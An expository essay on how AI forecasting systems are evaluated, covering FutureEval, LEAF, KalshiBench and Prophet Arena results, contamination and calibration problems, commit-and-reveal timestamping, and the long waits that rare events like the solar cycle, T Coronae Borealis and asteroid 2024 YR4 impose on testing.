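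Even a real margin over the price in the prompt could come from looking up a newer price on the day, which would close the ten-day gap without any insight into the event. Companies don't publish their prompts, so this is hard to check from outside, but organisers could settle it by recording what each system looked up. For natural events, the public weather forecast is the equivalent of the market price, and the same two comparisons apply: how much a system improves on the forecast it was given, and how well it does without one.

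### FutureEval's live opponents

FutureEval avoids the problem of the old human baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus runs it three times a year, with 300 to 500 questions and $50,000 in prizes for the developers of the best AI systems, which it calls bots. Prizes for rank can reward exaggerated forecasts, as the history of scoring since Finley has shown. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the questions, and the bots can't see their forecasts.

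In spring 2026, Metaculus compared the professionals with the ten best bots on 99 shared questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that none could make the team through luck on the shared ones. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions and an average of their distributions for numerical ones. The score is logarithmic, so a one-point lead on a yes-or-no question means that a team gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher than the other team did, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

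Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season with a human team:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
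| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. The last interval in the table is a rough calculation from those two numbers. The true gap could be several points in either side's favor. The change since 2025 is much too large to be noise, but the season's results don't show which team is better now.

In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots were ahead on the 21 numerical questions and behind on the 9 multiple-choice ones, but with so few questions, both results could easily be chance. The professionals did better individually than the team scores suggest. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer. Combining bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

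These results are for whole systems, and a language model with a simple search tool does worse. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give different models the same short prompt and a summary of the news. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of these bots finished in the top ten, and only the GPT-5.1 bot made the top 20.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion as the team scores. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers language models close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. He cites the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, where a bot was in first place on 20 August 2026 and AI systems held five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI forecasters now equal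 or beat the best people on traditional questions. FutureEval's summer result is equally compatible with that claim and with a small human lead.

Very little of this evidence concerns natural events. Metaculus lists 17 categories for the spring questions, including "Environment & Climate", "Natural Sciences" and "Space", but doesn't say how many questions each had. Its two examples of typical questions are about Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. The best available guide is ForecastBench's 2024 count, in which 37 of 722 questions from Metaculus, about 5%, were classed under environment and energy. At that rate, about five of the 99 spring questions that both the professionals and the bots answered would have been on those subjects.

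## Weather questions put to language models: LEAF, KalshiBench and Prophet Arena

Three more benchmarks put weather questions to language models. None of them compares the answers with a weather service's forecasts.

Of the three benchmarks, only *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has a large weather section. It tests 16 language models on three kinds of task: estimating the probability of an event, predicting a series of numbers, and predicting whether a number will rise or fall. The tasks cover share prices, commodities, electricity demand, weather and questions from the betting site Polymarket.

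KalshiBench and Prophet Arena take their questions from the betting market Kalshi. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tests five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 of these questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, which adds 20 new Kalshi events a day and tests models on each one several times before it ends.

| | LEAF | KalshiBench | Prophet Arena |
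|---|---|---|---|
| Weather questions | Temperatures in ten US cities, October 2025 to February 2026 | 9 of 300 (3%) | At most 9% of 1,367 events |
| Language models | 16 | 5 | 23, counting variants |
| What the models receive | Past temperatures, with or without text from the web | The question and its rules | News and market prices |
| Forecasts made before the outcomes? | No | No | Yes |

Prophet Arena is the only prospective test of the three. Its organisers log each forecast while the event is still open, and ask for a new one whenever the remaining time has halved. If the first forecast comes eight days before the close, the next ones follow at four days, two days and one day. The organisers leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when access to breaking news matters more than judgment.

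LEAF and KalshiBench are backtests. Tan and colleagues call LEAF a "living" benchmark because they keep adding newer data, but they already knew the outcomes when they built it. Its weather data stop in February 2026, while its share prices run to September, so models with recent training data are more likely to have seen the answers to the weather questions. For KalshiBench, Nel collected questions that had already been settled and kept those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff stated for any of the five models. Some of these questions may have opened before that date, so the filter may be less strict than it looks.

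### What the supplied text was worth

In LEAF's weather tasks, a model receives two weeks of hourly temperatures from a city such as Miami or Seattle. For the next three or seven days, it predicts the hourly temperatures, the daily highs and lows, and whether the minimum temperature will rise or fall by more than 1.5°C or do neither. Each model makes these predictions with and without "events", short texts about the coming weather that an AI search agent collected from the web.

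These are some of the results for three days ahead, first without the text and then with it. The errors are in standard deviations rather than degrees. Chronos-2 is a specialised model that predicts series of numbers and cannot read text.

| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.20 | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 52% → 70% | 46% → 69% | 38% → 63% | – |
| Error, hourly temperatures | 0.92 → 0.86 | 0.81 → 0.64 | 1.08 → 1.00 | 0.69 |
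| Error, daily highs and lows | 0.99 → 0.68 | 1.02 → 0.71 | 1.02 → 0.83 | 1.03 |

Without the text, all 11 language models with results predicted hourly temperatures less accurately than Chronos-2, and six did worse than a rule that simply repeats the last 24 hours. The text helped every model, but much more with daily highs and lows, where Gemini 3.7 Flash's error fell by 32%, than with hourly temperatures, where it fell by 6%.

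Copying published forecasts would explain this pattern, because LEAF's events include weather services' forecasts of daily highs and lows. In one of the paper's examples, a forecast for San Francisco on 18 December 2025, the text supplied to Gemini 3.1 Pro included the US National Weather Service's prediction of highs in the high 50s to low 60s Fahrenheit and lows in the low to mid 50s. Gemini gave the same ranges and converted them to Celsius. Tan and colleagues credit it with deducing that cloud from an approaching storm would narrow the gap between day and night temperatures, but this was already in several of the supplied texts.

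Another problem with the direction scores is that they probably depend partly on how LEAF words the question. Without any text, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 49% of the time at three days and 71% at seven, although weather normally gets harder to predict further ahead. The likely reason is that LEAF compares last night's minimum with the lowest temperature of the whole coming period. If last night and the next seven nights are independent and equally cold on average, last night is the coldest only one time in eight, so "down" is usually a good guess for a week ahead. Claude Opus 4.8 was right only 26% of the time at seven days, worse than random guessing, perhaps because it did not take this into account. A score for always answering "down" would show how much of the models' accuracy comes from the wording.

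### Dates inside the training data

Tan and colleagues also measured how much better models do on dates before their training cutoffs. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 past share prices and asked which way prices went next, for January 2023 to June 2024 and for October 2025 to April 2026. Accuracy was 147% higher for the earlier period.

The paper's introduction describes the gain as "up to 147%", but 147% is the average of 16 comparisons, raised by a few extreme cases. In the largest gain, Claude's accuracy was 68% on the old dates and 8% on the new ones. The median gain was about 99%, so accuracy was typically about twice as high on the old dates. Many of these shares rose strongly in 2023 and early 2024, which would also have helped a model that tends to answer "up". But Gemini's 92% accuracy on six-month price movements is hard to explain without memory.

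This test did not include weather, where the effect is probably smaller. Yang and colleagues asked models about 100 Kalshi events from before the models' cutoffs. Recall was poor for weather questions, such as the highest temperature in Miami on 29 August 2023. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that they recognised some of the weather events, but almost all the details they gave were false. One day's temperature in one city appears in far fewer texts than the share price of a famous company. Recall could still distort a backtest, because newer models may recall more and record-breaking days get plenty of press coverage.

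### Are the probabilities calibrated?

Nel uses the expected calibration error, as do Yang and colleagues. It resembles the calibration term in the decomposition of the Brier score, but averages the absolute gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies instead of their squares.

In KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.120, and the other four models ranged from 0.284 to 0.395. GPT-5.2, which wrote by far the most reasoning, had the largest error. Nel concludes that all five are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

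The second conclusion is doubtful, because most of the models seem to have misread the instructions. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was evidently stating its confidence in its own answer, so a confident and correct "no" was scored as a very bad forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "no" 204 times and gave 42 probabilities below 50%, and the other two reasoning models had a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Claude's probabilities mostly fit its answers (191 "no" answers and 177 probabilities below 50%), which may be the main reason it did best. If GPT-5.2's probabilities mean confidence in its own answers, it was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, so it was still overconfident, but by about 15 percentage points rather than 40.

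Nine questions are too few to measure calibration on weather. Claude answered seven of the nine climate and weather questions correctly, with a Brier score of 0.229. Three of the nine resolved as "yes", so someone who gave a probability of one-third every time would have scored 0.222, although nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

The errors in Prophet Arena are much lower, at 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.030 for the best model, OpenAI's o3, but the two benchmarks are not comparable. Prophet Arena's models could use news and market prices, and 76% of the events were about sport. Each event also has about 53 yes-or-no questions on average, such as whether each team in a league will win the championship. When only one answer can be yes, a model can be well calibrated on most of the questions by giving long shots low probabilities. Yang and colleagues don't report calibration for weather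 separately.

### Matching the market price

Prophet Arena includes the market's own forecasts, which KalshiBench leaves out for its 300 questions. The best model in Prophet Arena, GPT-5, roughly tied with the market, with a Brier score of 0.184 against 0.187 and a margin of error of 0.006 on each. Yang and colleagues also calculated the return from betting a dollar on every question according to each model's forecasts. Bets based on GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents per dollar on average, and none of the 23 models would have broken even.

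Since the prices were in the prompt, a model could match the market by copying them. To test how much the prices mattered, Yang and colleagues ran models on 100 events with both news and prices, prices only, news only, or neither. The models did best with both and worst with neither, but they did nearly as well with prices alone as with both. The news mainly made forecast quality more consistent.

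So in Prophet Arena, as in LEAF, a large part of the score may be due to the skill of whoever made the forecast that the model was given. A model with web access can always look up a forecast for tomorrow's weather. Its score then measures whether it can find and rely on a good source, which requires no understanding of the atmosphere.

### Is copying a forecast a skill?

A reasonable reply is that users want models to find and combine sources. Someone planning a picnic doesn't care whether the model understands cold fronts. Hurricane forecasters also consult several models before issuing an official track, and MicroDuet did well in the AI Weather Quest by correcting ECMWF's forecasts.

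Handling sources is also hard because some of them are wrong. Specialists checked 100 of LEAF's weather texts after two AI fact-checkers had approved them, and found that seven were invented or contradicted their sources. One described a fire-weather warning for Denver that the local office never issued. Another said the outlook for Seattle was warm and wet when the real outlook was cool and dry.

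More information can also make forecasts less accurate. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions with and without news articles. None of the questions was about weather, and there were only 25 in each subject. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment from 68% to 40%. Without news, one model correctly answered whether applications to a programme called MATS would open in March, but it answered incorrectly when given articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym.

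This is a good argument for testing models with web access, but if the skill is combining sources, the right baseline is the best published forecast, or a plain average of several, rather than climatology. Language models don't always add anything to such baselines. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers took several forecasting systems built around a language model and removed the model, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

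### One question in four versions

An examiner can separate these abilities by asking the same question four times, in separate sessions, with more information each time. In an invented example, the examiner asks on Tuesday, "Will Friday's highest temperature at this station be above 12°C?" Highs there average 12°C at this time of year, with a standard deviation of 6°C, but the question doesn't mention that. Tuesday was warm, at 18°C. A cold front is approaching, and a dynamical model forecasts 10°C for Friday, with a typical error of 2.5°C. Forecasts on the web average 9°C, with a typical error of 2°C. On Friday the high is 8°C, so the answer is no.

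An ideal forecaster, who makes the best possible use of each set of information, would do this:

| Version | Information | Probability of "yes" | Squared error | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data beyond place and date | 50% | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 2 | Recent temperatures | 62% | 0.38 | 0.236 |
| 3 | Recent temperatures and the dynamical model's forecast | 21% | 0.04 | 0.095 |
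| 4 | Full web access | 7% | 0.005 | 0.076 |

On this occasion the warm Tuesday was misleading, which is why a single question proves little. The last column is the average of the unavoidable error q(1 − q). If temperatures follow a normal distribution and the threshold is the median for the date, it equals

1/4 − arcsin(r²) / 2π

where r is the correlation between the best prediction from that information and the actual temperature. The table assumes that r is 0, 0.3, 0.91 and 0.94 in the four versions.

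Suppose that a language model's average Brier scores over many such questions are 0.27, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.08. If a report gave only the last score, the model would seem to have a skill of 68% over climatology, but readers would need the other three to see where that skill comes from.

Without data, anyone who knew the local climate would forecast 50% and score 0.25. The model scored 0.02 worse because it lacked knowledge of the climate or because its forecasts were overconfident. A constant forecast of about 36% would get the same score as the model.

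The improvement from 0.27 to 0.25 shows that the model learned something from the recent temperatures. But two weeks of readings also show what is normal for the season, and someone who simply assumed that three-tenths of Tuesday's departure from normal would remain on Friday would do better, scoring 0.236. The model would have to beat rules like this to show any understanding of the atmosphere. It would have a better chance if version 2 also included pressure and wind from upwind stations, which a meteorologist could use to detect the approaching front.

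The improvement from 0.25 to 0.10 comes from the dynamical model. The improvement shows that the language model can read a forecast and turn it into a sensible probability. But a simple formula that combines the forecast with its typical error of 2.5°C would score 0.095, so the language model has added nothing to the forecast. A score clearly below 0.095 would mean that the language model had corrected the forecast.

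The last step, from 0.10 to 0.08, measures searching and choosing among sources. This model found good forecasts, but simply averaging the web forecasts would score slightly better, at 0.076.

The examiner can also test directly for copying in version 3 by replacing the dynamical model's forecast on a few questions with one from a different week. If the false forecast is 25°C and no station in the region has been above 10°C, a model that checks its sources should discount the forecast, while one that copies will answer with a confident "yes". These questions should not count towards the score, because trusting a normally reliable source is the right policy.

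Versions 1 to 3 work only if the model has no access to the web, so the examiner has to turn off its search tools and save everything the model receives. Detecting the smaller effects also takes many questions. Even for an ideal forecaster, the advantage of version 2 over version 1 is only 0.014, and it takes about 240 independent questions for that to be twice its standard error. LEAF already has something like version 2 and a mixture of versions 3 and 4. The easiest improvement would be to score the weather service's own forecasts for the same cities and days.

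### Proof that a forecast came first

Prophet Arena's organisers log forecasts before the outcomes, but outsiders can't verify this. The date on a file doesn't prove when the forecast was made, since the file's author can change it. The simplest solution is to publish every forecast before the deadline on a site that records the time and that the forecaster doesn't control. This works well for a single forecaster, but in a competition, participants who submit later can copy earlier forecasts.

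A cryptographic hash makes it possible to fix a forecast publicly while keeping it secret. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Foresight Arena, the live competition for AI agents, uses this idea in a procedure called commit-and-reveal:

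1. The forecaster writes the forecast in a file and adds a long random string.
2. Before the deadline, the forecaster publishes the hash of the file. This is the commitment.
3. After the deadline, the forecaster publishes the file itself, including the random string.
4. Anyone can compute the file's hash and check that it matches the commitment.

The random string prevents guessing. There are only 101 whole-number percentages from 0 to 100, so without the string a rival could hash each possible forecast and see which one matched. One hash can cover a file with thousands of forecasts, so the method takes almost no effort.

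A hash doesn't contain a date, so someone other than the forecaster has to record when it appeared. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the current time, or the forecaster can put the hash on a public blockchain, a shared record with an approximate time for each entry that is very hard to alter.

The rules must also prevent selective revealing. With ten yes-or-no questions, a participant could commit to all 1,024 possible sets of answers and later reveal only the correct one. Organisers can stop this by accepting one commitment per registered participant and giving the worst possible score to any commitment that is never revealed.

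A valid commitment proves that the forecast existed at a certain time, but not which model produced it or that nobody edited it. To be sure of that, the organisers have to run the model themselves, as the earthquake testing centre in California did. The deadline also has to come early enough, because a forecast of Friday's highest temperature committed at five o'clock that afternoon may precede the official figure but probably comes after the warmest hour of the day.

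## The solar cycle, a nova and an asteroid: rare events and long waits

A weather question resolves within days, so a test can collect hundreds of outcomes in a season. Many astronomical events happen once in a decade or once in a lifetime, so a test based on them can outlast the models it evaluates. Astronomers made the forecasts in this section using physical theory, statistics and sometimes neural networks. None of the forecasts came from a language model, but testing one on the same questions would involve the same long waits and scarcity of outcomes.

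### Eclipses have known answers

A question about the next solar eclipse meets the formal rule for a prospective test, but a model can recall the answer from an almanac. Contamination therefore depends on when the answer became known, not when the event happens.

A model could also work out the date of an eclipse. Eclipses repeat after about 18 years, 11 days and 8 hours, a period called the saros. A total eclipse crossed India and China on 22 July 2009, so another will follow on 2 August 2027. The Earth makes a third of a turn in the extra eight hours, which moves the path west to North Africa.

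An examiner who wants to test calculation rather than recall can ask for something no almanac prints, such as the second at which the total phase of a solar eclipse begins at randomly chosen coordinates. The examiner can check the answer with astronomical software the same day, without waiting for the eclipse. This is a reasonable test of mathematics and programming, but it doesn't test judgment under uncertainty, because the right probability is always close to 0 or 100%. For someone in Luxor, the main uncertainty is whether clouds will hide the Sun.

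### Solar Cycle 25

The number of sunspots, which are dark magnetic patches on the Sun, rises and falls over about 11 years. An active Sun produces more of the storms that disrupt satellites and power grids, so satellite operators want to know years ahead how strong the next cycle will be. Cycle 25 began in December 2019. That month an international panel published its forecast in NOAA's *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update* (2019). NOAA's *Solar Cycle Progression* adds that the panel drew on nearly 50 forecasts from other researchers, and gives its ranges. The outcome comes from SIDC's *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024*, an article by the Belgian centre that keeps the official sunspot record:

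| | Panel's forecast, 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the peak (smoothed sunspot number) | 115 (range 105–125) | 161 |
| Date of the peak | July 2025 (range November 2024 – March 2026) | October 2024 |

The solar cycle peaked in October, one month before the panel's predicted range began. This miss is minor because the smoothed sunspot number fell only from 161 in October to 157 in November. The peak was also 40% higher than forecast, far outside the panel's range. The panel attached no probability to its ranges, so an examiner can't apply a proper scoring rule to them.

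Climatology would have done better than the panel. The average peak of the 24 earlier cycles, about 179, was 18 too high, while the panel's forecast was 46 too low. The panel expected a cycle similar to cycle 24, which had peaked at only 113, so its forecast was close to persistence. But the long-term average would have missed cycle 24's peak by 68, and a single outcome can make either baseline look good.

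Karak (2026), in *Solar Cycle Prediction*, collected more than 130 forecasts of the peak of Cycle 25, made between 2006 and 2024:

| Method | Average forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All methods | 132 | 39 |
| Machine learning | 133 | 36 |
| Magnetic field near the Sun's poles | 122 | 28 |

Forecasts based on the polar field have the best physical justification, because that field supplies the magnetic field from which the next cycle's sunspots form. They did well for Cycle 24 but worse than the average method for Cycle 25. Machine learning did no better than the other methods. Two neural networks published in 2019 forecast peaks of 57 and 229.

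Five papers from 2019 or earlier came within 10 of the true peak. With so many forecasts spread over such a wide range, some had to be close, and one cycle isn't enough to tell skill from luck. There were also fewer separate attempts than forecasts. Karak's table lists one 2019 machine-learning paper four times, with peaks of 59.4, 110.2 and 159.4 (twice). The 59.4 is probably a misprint, since it has the same error range as the 159.4. Anyone can pick out the most accurate method in this table, but it can't be checked against another peak until Cycle 26 reaches its own. NOAA expects that cycle to begin between January 2029 and December 2032, and Cycle 25 took almost five years to reach its peak.

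Some developers have revised their methods while waiting for the outcome. *Forecasting the solar cycle using variational data assimilation* (2025) reports that an early version of its method forecast a peak of 92 ± 10 in mid-2024. The date was nearly right, but the height was badly wrong. The developers later reran an improved version from the conditions of December 2018, but Cycle 25 was already close to its peak when they did so, which makes the rerun a backtest.

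Forecasts improved once the cycle was under way. In October 2023 NOAA forecast a peak of 137 to 173 between January and October 2024, and both the peak and its date fell within those ranges. Karak finds that forecasts in general came close only after 2022, when the number of sunspots was already climbing. NOAA's monthly updates are also easier to score than the panel's forecast, because they give ranges with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of containing the outcome. NOAA bases these ranges on the errors that the same method would have made at the same stage of earlier cycles.

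The official figure averages the sunspot number over 13 months, so nobody can confirm a peak until at least half a year later. In 2015 the record's keepers also changed the scale, so Karak multiplies older forecasts by about 1.43 (±0.1) to make them comparable. An examiner who asks a model for a ten-year forecast needs a rule for handling such changes.

### T Coronae Borealis

T Coronae Borealis, nicknamed the Blaze Star, is a pair of stars about 3,000 light-years away. One is a white dwarf, the small, dense remnant of a star, which draws gas from its larger companion. When enough has collected, the gas explodes, and the pair is visible to the naked eye for a few days. Astronomers saw this happen in 1866 and 1946, and old records suggest earlier eruptions in 1217 and 1787. The next eruption seemed likely in the mid-2020s.

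Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When will T Coronae Borealis next erupt as a nova?*, review the forecasts and add several possible dates of their own. *The Recurrent Nova TCrB* (2026) recalls an influential forecast that the astronomer Bradley Schaefer made in 2023, and adds a new one for 26 February 2027. As of 3 November 2026, according to EarthSky's *When will the Blaze Star erupt?* (2026), the star had not erupted. The forecasts then stood as follows:

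| Forecast | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, ± 1.3 years | Brightness records since 1842 | Range ended in October 2026 |
| 25 June 2026 | Whole number of orbits since earlier eruptions | Passed |
| 5–8 August 2026 | Position in the orbit in 1217 and 1787 | Passed |
| About December 2026 | Fading like that before the 1946 eruption | Open |
| 8 February 2027 | Whole number of orbits since earlier eruptions | Open |
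| 26 February 2027, ± 1 month | Formula for the time between eruptions | Open |
| Not before about May 2029 | Too little gas collected so far | Open |

Two days before the June date, Wood (2026) published *A 'new' star could finally appear in the night sky this week*, which told readers where to look. Pei and colleagues consider such dates useful only for planning observations, because no known mechanism makes the star erupt at a particular point in its orbit. With a new date every few months, one may well be right by chance.

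An event outside the forecast range does not refute the forecast. If Schaefer's ± 1.3 years is a standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, an eruption after 3 November 2026 had a probability of about 15%. The forecast for February 2027 is much bolder, because its margin of one month is about a seventeenth of the standard deviation of past intervals between eruptions.

Pei and colleagues also calculate probabilities from those intervals, which are 81.44, 78.39 and 79.75 years. (The middle figure would be too short for 1217 to 1787, but the first is the average of seven cycles that presumably took place between those dates.) They fit a normal distribution with a mean of 79.86 and a standard deviation of 1.53, and leave out the part that has already passed:

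P(eruption between t₀ and t₁) = (F(t₁) − F(t₀)) / (1 − F(t₀))

Here F(t) is the probability of an interval no longer than t. Given no eruption by 11 July 2026, the formula gave a probability of 30.2% for the rest of the year and 56.9% for the next 12 months. With still no eruption by 3 November, it gave 12% for the rest of 2026, because little of the year was left, and 61% for the next 12 months. A forecaster therefore has to keep updating the probability even if no eruption occurs.

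Three intervals are very little evidence. When Pei and colleagues left out one interval at a time, the 30.2% figure ranged from 20% to 64%. They call their results indicators, not physical predictions. The eruption will eventually show which dates were wrong, but it will be a single outcome, and the eruption after it should come around 2100.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and early calculations allowed a collision with the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, give these probabilities:

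| Date in 2025 | Probability of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 21 January | about 0.5% |
| 27 January | 1% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency's figure peaked at 2.8% on the same day and fell to 0.001% a week later, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). This agreement is not independent confirmation, because the agencies used the same observations and, according to Farnocchia's slides, compared results in January and agreed to cross 1% at the same time.

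A small chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 remained, and it rose to 4%. The James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, and de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that it will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km. They also rule out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

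### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

The Moon calculation shows how a correct probability can rise and then fall sharply. The asteroid's possible positions in 2032 formed a long, thin strip. Before February 2026, the best estimate of its position along that strip was −269,000 km, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position was between −260,500 and −257,870 km. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a position in that range is 4.2%, which matches the published 4%.

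Now suppose that new observations reduce the uncertainty but leave the best estimate exactly where it was:

| Standard deviation | Probability of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km | 4.2% |
| 8,000 km | 6.2% |
| 4,000 km | 1.4% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

As the strip shrinks, the Moon at first takes up a growing share of it. Later the strip is so short that the Moon lies near its end, and then outside it. In reality the estimate also moved, to −280,610 km with a standard deviation of 720 km, which put the impact zone about 28 standard deviations away. The new position was only half an old standard deviation from the previous estimate, so the old forecast of the position was good even though the 4% chance of impact fell to zero.

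The probability of an Earth impact rose and fell for the same reason. While it was rising, ESA called the rise "an expected result", which is true only in the sense that such rises are common. Astronomers can't expect a correct probability to rise on average, because if they expected tomorrow's figure to average 5%, they should already say 5% today. Less common but larger falls must balance the common small rises.

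An impact probability of 3.1% has a 96.9% chance of ending at zero and a 3.1% chance of ending at 100%, which averages to 3.1%. On 4 February 2025, Farnocchia simulated how the probability might change as observations came in. It would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would exceed 20%.

### One miss cannot confirm 3%

The asteroid's miss is almost no evidence about whether 3.1% was the right probability of impact. A miss had a 96.9% chance if the true risk was 3.1%, 99% if it was 1%, and 90% if it was 10%. The lowest forecast also gets the best Brier score, so someone who said 0% in January without looking at the data now has a perfect score.

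An examiner would need many asteroids with a 3.1% probability to check whether about 3 in 100 hit the Earth. Objects of this size hit the Earth about once every 5,000 years. Farnocchia concludes that a 1% alarm should occur about once every 50 years, since a hundred such alarms should include one impact. By the same reasoning, a 3.1% alarm should occur about once every 155 years.

The orbit calculations behind an asteroid's impact probability are much easier to check than the probability itself. They predict where every known asteroid will appear in the sky, and astronomers test these predictions with telescopes every night. If the errors match the stated uncertainties, that is good reason to trust the impact probabilities too. However, a normal distribution that fits ordinary errors may still not fit very unusual ones.

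The evidence needed to answer a forecasting question may already exist when the question is asked. *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that a survey may have photographed the asteroid in 2016, eight years before its discovery. A position that old would have greatly improved the early calculations of its path. If a model had found the images, its success would have come from an archive search, though this would not have been cheating. Forecasting the asteroid's path is more like forecasting an eclipse than a rainstorm, because the path was almost completely determined all along and the uncertainty came from a lack of measurements.

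### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that an examiner wants to know which of two models forecasts better. For each question, the examiner subtracts one model's squared error from the other's, then averages these differences. To detect a true average difference of δ, when the individual differences have a standard deviation of σ, takes about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

independent questions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference between equally good models at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1,

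n = (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 28² = 784

At one question a week, that takes 15 years.

These values of δ and σ describe a realistic case in which every event has a true probability of 50%, one model always forecasts 50%, and the other always forecasts 60%. The second model's squared error is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, while the first model's is always 0.25. The differences are −0.09 and +0.11, so their average is 0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.1. It therefore takes 784 questions to detect that the second model's forecasts are always ten percentage points too high.

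Halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed, so detecting a difference of 0.005 would take 3,136 questions, or 60 years. In 2025, ForecastBench reported a difference of 0.02 between the superforecasters and the best language model. Detecting a difference of that size would take 196 questions with the same σ, or almost four years.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to test. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives certain asteroids a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, while another gives them 1%. By the same formula, telling the two forecasters apart would take about 2,100 such asteroids, of which about 66 would hit. With one such asteroid every 155 years, the test would take more than 300,000 years.

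### When the outcomes are related

The obvious way to save time is to ask more questions each week, for instance about rain in many towns. But one storm can decide many of the answers. If the examiner asks m questions a week, and the score differences within a week have an average correlation of ρ, the number of questions needed rises to

784 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the same effect that reduced the AI Weather Quest's 29,000 grid points to about 100 independent ones. Here are the weeks needed, assuming that different weeks are independent:

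| Questions per week | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 78 | 114 | 290 |
| 100 | 8 | 47 | 241 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 40 | 236 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, asking ten questions a week shortens the test from 15 years to less than six. Another 990 questions a week save only about one more year. However many questions the examiner adds, the test can't take less than 784 × ρ weeks, which is 235 weeks here. Choosing places far apart, or different kinds of event, helps more because it lowers ρ.

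Score differences in successive weeks can also be correlated. If the correlation from one week to the next is r, and it is multiplied by r for each further week, the number of weeks needed grows by a factor of (1 + r) / (1 − r). With r = 0.3 and one question a week, a wait of 15 years becomes 28 years.

### Models change faster than the evidence arrives

When the panel published its solar cycle forecast in December 2019, OpenAI's newest language model was GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs. A weekly test that began with GPT-2's first release in February 2019 would still have more than seven years to run. KalshiBench tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and LEAF tested Opus 5 about a year later. A test that takes more than a year will therefore often finish after most users have replaced the model. Analysis can add to the delay, as it did for the Californian earthquake forecasts,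 whose full evaluation appeared eight years after the last forecast.

A late result can still show whether a general method works, such as correcting a dynamical model's errors, and that finding may also apply to later versions. But a late result is little help to someone who must choose a model this month. Backtests give results much sooner, but they are valid only if the examiner can keep later information from the model.

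### Frequent events

Solar flares, which are sudden bursts of radiation, would allow a faster test than the solar cycle. Satellites measure their strength continuously, so an examiner could ask every day whether a flare of class M or above, strong enough to disturb radio communication, will occur in the next 24 hours. NOAA already publishes daily flare probabilities, which would be a demanding baseline. If the days were independent, 784 questions would take just over two years. But a large group of sunspots can face the Earth for almost two weeks and produce flares on many of those days. If the score differences on successive days have a correlation of 0.3, the test would take four years.

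The base rate of strong flares also changes during the test, because they are common near the peak of the solar cycle and rare near its minimum. Near the minimum, always forecasting "no" gives an excellent Brier score, as it did for tornadoes in 1884. The baseline should therefore come from the previous few weeks rather than the long-term average. Forecasting tomorrow's flares well doesn't prove that a model can forecast the next solar cycle, which depends on slower processes.

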